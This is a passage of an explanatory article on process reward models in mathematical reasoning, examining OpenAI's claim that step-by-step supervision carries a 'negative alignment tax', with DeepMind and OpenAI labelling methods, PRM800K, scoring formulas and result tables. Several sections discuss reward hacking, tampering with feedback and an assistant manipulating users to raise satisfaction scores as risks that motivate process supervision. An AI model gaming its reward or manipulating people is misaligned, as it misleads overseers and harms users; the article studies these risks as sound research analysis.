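# Process reward models in mathematical reasoning and the claim of a negative alignment tax

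## The claim that step-by-step supervision makes models both safer and more capable

A process reward model (PRM) estimates whether each step of a written solution is correct, while an outcome reward model (ORM) estimates only whether the final answer is correct. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind asked people to mark the steps of a language model's mathematics solutions, then trained a PRM on the marks. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did something similar on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They concluded that feedback on steps has a "negative alignment tax". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and an alignment tax is any loss of performance that results. If the tax is negative, the safer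 method also performs better, so a developer has no reason to skip it.

### Written solutions

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given a mathematics question, it can answer at once or first write out its working, called a chain of thought. Writing out the working often helps. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a fairly small model on school problems, which then solved 20.6% of them with written working and 5.2% without. Lightman (2023) gave two explanations in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk to OpenAI's online forum that July. Writing out steps gives the model more computation before the answer, and it shifts the output toward the part of the training text in which people reason carefully. But Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical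 Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, found that on harder problems the models of the day did worse when they wrote out steps first.

In this research, the generator is the model that writes solutions, and a step is one line or short passage of a solution. Most of the early experiments used problems from two datasets.

Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic to solve. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The solution has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each.

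MATH, a dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. In one short problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different groups of two he can choose. Two yellows make one group, and two different colours out of four make six more, so the answer is 7. In 2021 the large models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got between 3.0% and 6.9% of MATH right, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right out of a sample of 20.

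Those scores are now out of date. Lightman already called GSM8K more or less solved in 2023, and newer datasets cover research mathematics, such as *CrowdMath* (2026), which records how mathematicians make progress together on open problems. GSM8K and MATH still matter for OpenAI's claim because DeepMind ran its experiments on GSM8K and OpenAI ran its main ones on MATH.

A computer can grade the final answers in both datasets because each problem has one short correct answer, but it has no answer key for the working. Suppose a solution to the marble problem adds the number of colours, four, to the number of yellow marbles, three. The method is nonsense, but the automatic grader marks the solution correct because the total, 7, matches the correct answer.

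### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Outcome supervision gives feedback based only on whether the final answer is correct, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the solution. The bad marble solution gets full marks under outcome supervision, but a reader giving process supervision would mark the addition wrong. Outcome supervision takes little work once an answer key exists, whereas process supervision in 2022 and 2023 needed people who could follow the mathematics.

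Either kind of supervision can be used to train a reward model, a second model that scores what the first one writes. The general method began outside mathematics. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank a model's replies to many kinds of requests, trained a reward model to predict which replies the contractors would prefer, and used its scores to train the language model further. The result was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

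The simplest use of a reward model is to choose among solutions. In best-of-N, the generator writes N solutions to the same problem, say 100, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Majority voting uses no reward model and picks the most common final answer among the samples. It is a surprisingly strong baseline, so there is little reason to train a reward model that can't beat it.

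The other use is reinforcement learning. The generator produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward can come from an answer key, an ORM or a PRM.

Best-of-N selection uses the PRM to choose among solutions that the generator would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning uses it to change what the generator writes. If the PRM's scoring is flawed, reinforcement learning can train the generator to regularly produce whatever the PRM wrongly rewards.

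### What counts as an alignment tax

Wiktionary's earliest citation for *alignment tax* is an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano reasoned that he might compromise on having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants if this conflicted with having a competent one.

In the Anthropic paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured this tax by running the same models on the same tests with and without an alignment method, a long prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two Python programming tests, the prompt lowered the small models' scores and raised those of the two largest. On Lambada, a language-prediction test, it slightly lowered scores at every size. They reported these results under the heading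 "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", so the idea that the tax might be negative predates OpenAI's phrase "negative alignment tax".

Ouyang and colleagues found the usual, positive alignment tax. Training on human preferences made their model worse than the original GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary training text into the process. They worried that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax, and that capable systems may then be released unaligned.

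So far the tax is lost performance. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on a forum for AI safety discussion, defines it more broadly, as any extra cost of making the system aligned, including developer time and computing. Jan Leike, a co-author of both the InstructGPT paper and *Let's Verify Step by Step*, separated the costs in a 2022 post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike proposed to express it as the extra computing the aligned model needs at the time of use to catch up. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.
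- A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work itself: researchers, computing, payment for human feedback. His rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
- A time-to-deployment tax is delay. For GPT-3 the alignment pipeline took about nine months.

Leike uses the term "negative performance tax" for cases where alignment training raises a model's scores. OpenAI makes this kind of claim about process supervision, but the claim does not cover the development tax. Someone has to read the steps, and a method can easily produce better answers while costing far more to set up.

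OpenAI also used a different baseline from Askell and colleagues, who compared a model with its own unaligned version. OpenAI compared a PRM with an ORM, so "negative" in its claim means better than outcome supervision, not better than no feedback.

### OpenAI's wording

In "Let's Verify Step by Step", Lightman and colleagues wrote that "process supervision in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". They called the method "inherently safer" than outcome supervision because it rewards good reasoning directly instead of using the outcome as a proxy. They hoped its better performance would lead developers to adopt it, but wrote that nobody yet knew how far the results would carry over beyond mathematics.

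OpenAI's announcement of 31 May 2023, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, moved that caveat into the claim itself with the words "at least in the math domain". It added that process supervision might offer "the best of both worlds" if the results generalized. In July, Lightman told his audience only that "it's possible" that process supervision is an example of a negative alignment tax. He explained the ordinary tax as a result of not cutting corners, since a model that has to do things the way people do them may reach its objective less often.

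Lightman and colleagues tested the capability claim in an experiment that compared reward models by how often each one picked a solution with the right final answer. They supported the safety claim with arguments and citations to earlier work, including the DeepMind study, rather than an experiment.

A second gap is that OpenAI presented it as a benefit that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse, but the paper didn't test this. Lightman and colleagues used the human feedback to train the reward model. They kept the generator fixed and deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work. OpenAI's statement is a reasonable prediction of what would happen if someone trained a generator with process supervision.

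### Five claims in one

"Safer and more capable" is too loose to check. Pulled apart, OpenAI's wording contains five statements, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Process supervision leads to more correct answers. The measure is final-answer error, the share of problems whose final answer is wrong.
2. It leads to sounder reasoning. The measure is trace error: among solutions with a correct final answer, the share that contain at least one wrong step. The bad marble solution counts here and escapes the first measure.
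3. It leads to less exploitation of the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through flaws in how it is computed, without doing the intended task. Tampering goes further and means influencing the people or machinery that give the feedback. Lightman and colleagues had both in view when they warned that a model could learn to exploit a reward based on outcomes.
4. It makes the reasoning more readable. OpenAI's word was "interpretable", which can mean two things. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow and check a solution. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the computation that actually produced the answer.
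5. It produces reasoning that humans endorse. Approval is a fact about the people who judge the steps, and people can approve a wrong step or reject a right one that they don't follow.

These do not necessarily change together. A clear, friendly solution can be wrong, and a correct one can be so compressed that only a specialist could check it. The main problem for the safety half of the claim is that a rise in correct answers is no evidence about the third statement, since the same rise would occur if a model had learned to game the answer key.

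### Why one method might deliver all five

There is still a good argument for expecting step-by-step supervision to make models both safer and more capable, and much of it comes from the structure of mathematics, where one mistake usually ruins a solution. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each step is right 95% of the time independently of the others, and any error spoils the answer. Then about 36% of solutions succeed. If each step is right 98% of the time, about 67% succeed. Whatever makes individual steps sounder should therefore also make answers better.

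Feedback on steps also carries more information. Lightman and colleagues explain this in terms of credit assignment, which means working out which part of a long process caused the result. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so labeling one more as wrong provides little training signal to a reward model. For a ten-step solution, an outcome label distinguishes two cases, right and wrong, while a label marking the first mistake distinguishes eleven, since the mistake could be at any of the ten steps or there could be none.

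Uesato and colleagues pointed out that labellers have to understand a step before they can judge it good, so training on their judgements should favour steps that people understand and endorse. Training on outcomes doesn't assess the steps, so it will reinforce a strategy nobody can follow if that is the easiest route to a right answer.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, makes the fullest case that process supervision prevents reward hacking. Ought was then building AI tools for reviewing scientific literature, and OpenAI cited the essay when it called process supervision "inherently safer". The essay compares process-based systems to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and each module, although they had no record of similar telescopes to go on.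 If people judge an AI system by whether each part does its job for good reasons, the system has no outcome measure to game. Ought called this "safety by construction". Uesato and colleagues added that rewarding each action on its own merits removes the incentive to tamper with later feedback.

The essay also argued that supervising reasoning could make AI more capable, but for a different reason from OpenAI's. Outcome data for long-range forecasts or policy decisions is hard or impossible to get. An AI that can learn only from outcomes is therefore not much use for these tasks, while one that learns from judgements of its reasoning might be useful. Ought expected the capability and safety arguments to merge in the long run.

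On tasks that do have a measurable outcome, however, Stuhlmüller and Byun expected the opposite of what OpenAI later reported. They wrote that one could almost always do better on any single metric by training the whole system end to end for it, citing computer vision and language processing, where outcome-trained systems had displaced more structured ones. A negative tax was news because even the people who made the safety argument thought process supervision would probably lower benchmark scores.

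The claim may not hold outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expected feedback on steps and feedback on final answers to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step in a maths problem seldom helps anyone reach the right answer. By contrast, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction may score well by manipulating its users, in which case improving the score makes the process worse.

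## How people labelled solution steps and how the labels became a score

At both DeepMind and OpenAI, process supervision began with people reading solutions a language model had written and marking where each one went wrong. The two teams gave these people slightly different instructions, so a "correct" step means something slightly different in each dataset.

### DeepMind's labels

Uesato and colleagues gave each annotator a GSM8K problem, the dataset's reference solution and a solution from the generator. The annotator had to find the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. A step was a major mistake if its information was wrong, or if the solver could not reach a correct solution from there "without undoing that step". The second condition covers steps that contain nothing false but commit the solution to an approach that can't work.

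Once a labeller identifies the first major mistake in a solution, every step before it gets the label "correct", and the mistake and every step after it get the label "incorrect".

The labelling budget was small, so the team used only hard problems, where the generator's most common answer was wrong. They took three solutions per problem. Even on these problems, some of the sampled solutions were right.

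Candidates for the labelling work took a test of four solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed about the first major mistake. Only 21 of 91 passed by getting at least three right. The team collected duplicate labels for a fifth of the training problems, then discarded the work of four annotators who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. When the researchers looked into the disagreements, they found that these four had typically simply made errors. Discarding this work and removing ambiguous problems cut the data by about 20%, leaving 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

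The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because the team had used the same duplicate labels to decide which annotators to drop.

Agreement was much weaker in a second task, judging solutions with correct final answers to measure trace error. Annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a whole solution was sound, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.34. Most of these solutions were sound, so two annotators who said "correct" nearly every time would agree about 80% of the time without reading anything.

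Uesato and colleagues attributed the gap to the kind of mistake involved. A solution with a wrong answer often has one clearly bad step, whereas a flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer can be subtle. In one case an annotator rejected a solution because of a blank step before the final answer, though the researchers would have accepted it. This is a problem for process supervision, because people were most reliable on solutions that an answer key would have rejected anyway.

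The team also tried having annotators rewrite the first bad step correctly, but gave up. Some annotators put the result of a calculation before the calculation itself, which is hard for a model that writes from left to right. Others stuck too closely to the reference solution even when the generator was following a different, valid approach. The researchers could also measure agreement between labels, but had no easy way to do so for corrections.

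### PRM800K

OpenAI's dataset, PRM800K, is about 80 times larger. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. They removed quality-control labels and labels from tasks that a labeller couldn't complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. MATH has only 7,500 training problems, so the team moved 4,500 test problems into training and kept the other 500 for evaluation. All the solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that the team trained to write one step per line.

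OpenAI took a while to find people who could do this work. Lightman told OpenAI's forum that the team hired a lot of mathematics and physics PhD students, who wanted a job that was like being a teaching assistant and paid a little more. He expected harder mathematics to need still more expert labellers and to cost more. This is part of what Leike called the development tax.

Before the main phase, each labeller had to answer 30 screening questions. Researchers had marked in advance which steps it was reasonable to call wrong, and labellers were accepted if they agreed at least 75% of the time. The team then mixed 10 to 20 such questions into each round of work, dropped labellers whose quality fell too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. This checking was worthwhile because bad labels do harm. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports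 that a standard PRM was highly sensitive to errors artificially added to the PRM800K labels.

OpenAI's labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Lightman and colleagues worried that a reference solution would bias labellers toward one way of solving the problem, and DeepMind's trouble with corrected steps suggests the worry was justified. They supplied the answer because it sometimes helps labellers sort out their own misunderstandings. But a labeller who sees that a solution ends in the wrong answer knows it must contain an error, so the step labels could be influenced by the outcome.

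In the first of two labelling phases, the generator proposed several alternatives for each next step, and the labeller rated all of them. Many alternatives were nearly the same, and labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. This phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

In the second phase, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeller read each one until the first bad step. In each of ten rounds, the team used the latest PRM to rank many solutions to each problem, gave labellers the highest-ranked ones with wrong final answers, and retrained the PRM on the new labels. Lightman and colleagues called the selected solutions "convincing wrong-answer solutions". They reasoned that such a solution must contain at least one step the PRM had misjudged, so labelling it should teach the PRM more than labelling an obvious mistake. A smaller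 simulation later supported this.

In one record from a late round, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The generator's solution has 16 steps and ends with 320,000, while the right answer is 40,000. The first two steps restate the problem and propose factoring both numbers, and the labeller marked them neutral. The third step rewrites 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is actually 320,000, and the labeller marked it negative. The other 13 steps have no labels, though several are right, such as the count of how many times 2 divides 20!. The labeller spent a little over four and a half minutes on the task. The PRM had given this solution a score of only 0.011, so the most "convincing" wrong solution available could evidently still be a poor one.

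The selection of solutions skewed PRM800K heavily toward wrong ones. In the first phase, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly, but only 13.2% did in the second, for 14.2% overall. Individual steps were correct much more often, at 73.1%, because a wrong solution usually starts with several good steps.

This imbalance matters for the claim about sound reasoning because PRM800K contains many solutions with wrong answers but relatively few that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, as the bad marble solution does. The second phase mostly screened out solutions of that kind, except for some that the team added by hand or that the automatic grader had misjudged.

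Even so, the labels have proved useful for training models to find errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) compared PRMs trained on human, model-written and rollout labels. The PRM trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled set, was the best at locating the first wrong step, although it had the least data.

### What people endorsed

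A labeller read one step of a solution and chose one of three ratings. A positive rating meant that the step was correct and reasonable, and a negative rating meant that it was incorrect or unreasonable. In its announcement, OpenAI described the resulting reasoning as "endorsed by humans" and spoke of a "human-approved process", but nobody asked the labellers whether they would have solved the problem that way or would trust a system that reasoned like this.

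Lightman and colleagues give two conflicting definitions of the third rating, neutral. In the main text, neutral stands for ambiguity, and labellers could use it for subtly misleading steps and for valid steps that were poor suggestions. In Appendix D, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress toward the solution. A subtly misleading step is therefore neutral under the first definition but presumably negative under the second.

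The written instructions for the second phase are much closer to the appendix. They call the three ratings Great, Okay and Bad. Okay is for steps that are correct but redundant, such as a restatement of the problem or a remark like "Great job!" In one example, the problem is to find the last digit of 2 to the power of 10,000, and a solution works out 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The labeller should rate the early steps Great, because the last digits help to show the pattern. Somewhere between the sixth and tenth powers, the labeller should switch to Okay, because by then the solution is stalling.

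A Great step also had to be checkable in about 30 seconds, perhaps with a calculator or a quick search for a theorem. If the labeller needed pencil and paper to confirm a step, the step was Bad, even if it was true, because it wasn't explained well enough. OpenAI's labels therefore combine correctness with legibility, which are separate benefits in the safety argument. A PRM that learned these labels well would favour readable steps, but a reader couldn't tell from a low score alone whether a step was wrong or just badly explained.

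OpenAI's instructions were also more lenient than DeepMind's about wrong turns. Labellers could still rate a sensible attempt Great if it led nowhere, as long as the dead end wasn't obvious at the time, because OpenAI wanted its models to learn to recover from such attempts. DeepMind counted a step that the solver would have to undo as a major mistake.

Because labellers rated one step at a time, in the first phase they sometimes approved every step of a solution that was making little progress. After the labeller rated the alternatives for a step, the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none were positive. If all were negative, the labeller could write a step instead. Lightman and colleagues reported that solutions often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". Other solutions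 kept producing negative steps and needed constant human help. Labelling whole solutions written in advance avoided getting stuck during data collection, but the problem of acceptable steps that make little progress can return in a worse form when a generator learns to maximize a PRM's score.

### What the reward models learned to predict

Both teams based their outcome reward models on the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues, which learned to judge whether a finished solution was correct. The differences between an ORM and the two PRMs are easiest to see in a single example. Suppose the generator gets the cookie problem wrong by writing 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, then 8 × 12 = 86 cookies, then 86 ÷ 16 ≈ 5.4 cookies each. The second step is a slip, and the third is a correct division of the wrong number. These are the targets for each model during training:

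| Step | ORM | DeepMind's PRM | OpenAI's PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | incorrect | correct | positive |
| 8 × 12 = 86 cookies | incorrect | incorrect | negative |
| 86 ÷ 16 ≈ 5.4 each | incorrect | incorrect | no label |

The ORM's target is the same at every point in a solution because it depends only on the final answer. OpenAI trained its ORM to make a prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word) and used the prediction at the last token as the solution's score. DeepMind trained its ORM to make a prediction after each step.

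Partway through a solution, an ORM therefore estimates how likely a solution that starts this way is to reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues call a model that estimates this a value model, and distinguish it from a PRM, which should judge the current step regardless of what follows. The two scores can differ a lot, since a flawless first step on a problem that the generator nearly always gets wrong should have a high PRM score and a low value. Rollout labels also measure future success, although developers use them to train PRMs.

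After the last token of each step, OpenAI's PRM assigns a probability to each of the three ratings. Training raises the probability of the rating the labeller chose. The penalty for a step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that rating, so it is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The model can score all the steps in one pass over the solution.

DeepMind's PRM predicts something slightly different, whether all the steps so far are correct. The team considered 1,560 solutions too few to train it from scratch, so they started with the trained ORM and adjusted it gently using the human labels. Because the ORM had already learned from final answers, the resulting PRM is a less pure example of process supervision than OpenAI's.

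The last column of the table has a blank because Lightman and colleagues chose to stop labelling at the first error, partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. With labels only up to that point, process supervision adds just the location of the mistake. Labels on later steps would have given it a further advantage.

They also wanted the two methods to require a similar amount of human work. MATH has an answer key, but in a field without one, a person can only establish that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it. Someone who reads from the top and stops at the first mistake has done the work needed for both kinds of label.

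Stopping at the first error also avoids having to decide what "correct" means for later steps, which is often unclear. The division of 86 by 16, for example, is correct arithmetic but a useless step. Zhang and colleagues likewise removed every step after the first error from their rollout data to avoid confusing the model.

### Credit assignment

The ORM's column in the table also shows why credit assignment is hard. The first step is right, yet its target is "incorrect". An ORM can learn that the step is right only by comparing many solutions. The line 4 × 2 = 8 will appear in many solutions that succeed, while 8 × 12 = 86 will appear almost entirely in ones that fail, so with enough data, training can attribute the error to the second step.

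A reward model trained only on whether final answers are correct has to infer which step in a failed solution was wrong, and this gets harder as problems get harder. If only 5% of attempts at a problem succeed, a correct first step that appears in all of them is labelled "incorrect" 95% of the time. A process reward model doesn't have to infer where the error is, because a person has already marked the bad step. Lightman and colleagues believe this explains the strong performance of process supervision.

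An ORM also learns from false positives, solutions like the bad marble one whose target is "correct" although the reasoning is wrong. Lightman told OpenAI's forum that false positives accounted for part of the gap between the two kinds of reward model, and he thought the PRM's more detailed feedback accounted for the rest. He suggested that far more outcome data might close the part due to feedback, since an ORM would then have many more solutions to compare. More data of the same kind wouldn't obviously help with false positives, because their targets are wrong. On DeepMind's easier problems, where bad reasoning rarely reaches the right answer, the ORM learned to recognize bad steps fairly well from final answers alone.

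### From step scores to a solution score

To choose among solutions, a system needs one number for each. Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and calculated it by multiplying the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pₖ is the PRM's probability that step k is correct, for each step from 1 to n. Labelling stopped at the first error, so the PRM trained on steps whose predecessors a labeller had already accepted. Each pₖ therefore estimates the chance that step k is right given that the earlier steps are right, and the product estimates the chance that all the steps are right. This doesn't require assuming that the steps are independent, which would be unrealistic because they build on each other.

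DeepMind's target makes this multiplication unnecessary. If a model predicts whether all the steps so far are correct, its prediction at the last step is already a prediction about the whole solution.

OpenAI also tried using the minimum, which means scoring a solution by its weakest step. In addition, the team had to decide whether neutral should count as positive or negative, which gave four versions. These are the shares of the 500 test problems for which each version picked a solution with the right final answer, out of as many as 1,860 solutions per problem:

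| | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst versions differ by only four problems. OpenAI used the product and counted neutral labels as positive, but these results give little reason to prefer that version.

The treatment of neutral steps made surprisingly little difference. If neutral counts as negative, one harmless remark at the start of a perfect solution should bring its score close to zero. For most problems, the many solutions to choose from probably included a correct one without filler. The treatment might matter more with only a handful of solutions per problem.

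The product and the minimum can rank two solutions in opposite orders when the solutions differ in length. Suppose one solution has five steps, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct, and another has twenty steps at 0.98. The product is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774 for the short solution and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.668 for the long one, so the short one ranks higher. The minimum is 0.95 for the short solution and 0.98 for the long one, so the long one ranks higher, although it has four times as many steps where an error could occur.

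Lightman and colleagues describe this as a slight bias of the product against solutions with more steps. If the step probabilities were accurate, this would not be a bias, because the long solution really would be more likely to contain an error. But OpenAI's large PRM leaned slightly toward positive labels, and a small error in each step's probability compounds when the formula multiplies twenty probabilities. The product also depends on where the line breaks fall. If a writer splits a step scored 0.95 into two and the PRM gives each half 0.95, the solution's score drops by 5% even though the mathematics is the same.

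Later researchers have mostly treated the formula as a matter of convention. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for those that give other kinds of score. A third option is to use only the last step's score. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), that option and the product were never more than about one percentage point apart on average, across the three generators with reported results. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that the product or minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human step labels, while the last score worked better for those trained on rollout labels. This makes sense because a rollout label already estimates whether the whole solution will succeed, so multiplying these estimates counts the same risk repeatedly.

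A system can also combine scores with voting. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind added up the scores of all the solutions that shared a final answer, chose the answer with the largest total, and kept the highest-scoring solution with that answer. Suppose two solutions give the answer 6, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and a third gives 8, with a score of 0.7. Best-of-N picks 8, while the weighted vote picks 6 by 0.9 to 0.7. Weighted voting lowered final-answer error by about one percentage point in the DeepMind study, but Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain.

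All these comparisons are based on final answers, so they can't show which formula selects better reasoning. With the product, deleting a step removes a number below 1 from the multiplication. A solution that omits part of the argument can therefore score higher than the complete version, unless the PRM gives later steps lower scores because of the gap.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested this by deleting one step from a solution, adding the shortened copy to a pool of 32 solutions, and checking whether the selected solution changed. It compared the product with the geometric mean, which adjusts for length by taking the nth root of the product of n step scores. In all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two datasets, the selected solution changed more often under the product, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For a recent PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team, however, the difference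 was only one or two points and could have been due to chance.

With the same PRM and the unedited solutions, the two formulas selected correct final answers about equally often. Each selected a correct answer on 447 of 500 GSM8K problems, and on 500 MATH problems the product did so 372 times and the geometric mean 369 times. They picked different solutions on 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH problems, but in most of those cases both solutions had the right answer. Zheng didn't establish which of the two was better reasoned.

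## Whether step supervision picked more correct answers

The claim that process supervision leads to more correct answers rests mainly on OpenAI's comparison of its two reward models. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, all from one generator. They built the generator from the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict text, not on human preferences. They compared the reward models by best-of-N, with majority voting as a baseline.

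### The GPT-4 experiment

| Selection method | Correct final answers | Problems out of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRM | 78.2% | 391 |
| ORM | 72.4% | 362 |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 348 |

The PRM got 29 more problems right than the ORM, which got only 14 more than majority voting. If two equally good methods got different results on 100 of the 500 problems, their totals would typically differ by about 10. A lead of 14 could be luck, but a lead of 29 is hard to explain that way. Lightman conceded in a talk at OpenAI's forum that the ORM was "not that much better" than voting.

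The PRM led at every value of N, the number of solutions sampled per problem, and its lead grew as N rose. It also led in all five groups when the team sorted the problems by how often the generator solved them. Extra samples helped most on the hardest group, where a correct solution may appear only once in hundreds of attempts.

In one such problem, the task is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. The generator solved it 0.1% of the time, or about twice in 1,860 attempts. Two correct answers would almost never win a majority vote, but the PRM ranked a correct solution first. Lightman and colleagues chose this example because the PRM succeeded, and they also published failures. In one, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The generator missed half of the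 favourable cases and answered 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the PRM did not detect the mistake.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the gap of 5.8 percentage points does not isolate the effect of step labels. The PRM was trained on the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K, most of them chosen because they were convincing but wrong. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. Its training set was more than ten times larger than the PRM's and did not overlap with it. OpenAI wanted the strongest possible version of each model. An ORM trained on PRM800K alone would have been trained mostly on incorrect solutions, and adding random solutions to correct the balance did not improve it.

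The gap therefore combines the effects of step labels, the choice of instructive solutions, and the harm from an answer key that marks solutions like the bad marble one as correct. The ORM's larger training set narrows the gap.

Some of the test problems were probably in the online text used to train GPT-4. This could raise all three scores, but there is no obvious reason it would favour the PRM.

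### Same solutions, different labels

To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with models that had used about 200 times less computing in pretraining. Human labels for so many experiments would have cost too much, so the large PRM took the labellers' place. The team sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labelled each set in three ways:

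- **Process labels from the large PRM.** It marked each step up to the first wrong one. A step counted as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative.
- **Outcome labels from the large PRM.** A solution counted as correct only if the PRM accepted every step.
- **Outcome labels from the answer key.** A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched.

The small reward models then chose among 500 solutions per test problem. Those trained on process labels picked correct answers most often at every training set size, and those trained on outcome labels from the large PRM did noticeably better than those trained on outcome labels from the answer key.

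When process labels and outcome labels come from the same PRM, they agree on whether each solution is correct. Only the process labels show where the first error is, so the difference in performance measures the value of knowing its location. The two kinds of outcome label differ mainly on solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so comparing them shows how much those solutions hurt an ORM.

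Lightman and colleagues considered the large PRM's outcome labels the more relevant baseline because they thought MATH exaggerates the problem of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, but they invited readers to decide for themselves. That baseline suits the scientific question of whether locating errors helps, but it suits the negative-tax claim less well. A developer with an answer key can produce outcome labels with almost no effort, whereas the large PRM's outcome labels require a judge that can check every step, and OpenAI had needed human step labels to build that judge. The developer's real alternative to process supervision is therefore the answer key, which process supervision beat by an even wider margin, though partly because the key mislabeled some solutions.

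These experiments use a model instead of human labelers, and a model's mistakes may be more regular than people's and so easier for a smaller model to learn. This might make the results for all the labels from the large PRM look better than they would with human labels.

OpenAI used the same setup to measure the benefit of showing labellers convincing wrong solutions. A small PRM, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The team filled 80% of each new training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers, and the other 20% with the highest-scoring solutions that remained, right or wrong. They compared the slopes of lines fitted to the results and estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random sampling. Lightman described the improvement as "a little bit better, but not a lot better".

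The figure doesn't measure what OpenAI saved when it collected PRM800K. OpenAI retrained the selecting PRM after every round of that project, but when it tried retraining at small scale, the process was unstable and the resulting models were no better. OpenAI's most efficient form of process supervision also relied on outcome labels, because the selection method needs to know which solutions end in a wrong answer.

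### New exam questions

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large reward models on exams published after the team had compiled GPT-4's pretraining data. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which cover first-year college material for American high-school students, and the AMC 10 and 12, which are mathematics competitions. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | PRM | ORM | Majority voting | Questions |
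| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% | 45 |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 60 |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 45 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% | 84 |
| All | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% | 234 |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but the rows add up to 234.)

OpenAI took these results as evidence that the PRM still works after a modest change of subject. That seems fair, since PRM800K contains no chemistry or physics. However, the ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so part of the PRM's lead over the ORM there reflects the ORM's poor performance. Compared with voting, the PRM gained about ten questions across the AP exams and about 17 on the AMC. On the AMC, which most resembles MATH, the PRM beat the ORM by only three or four questions out of 84.

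### DeepMind's near-tie

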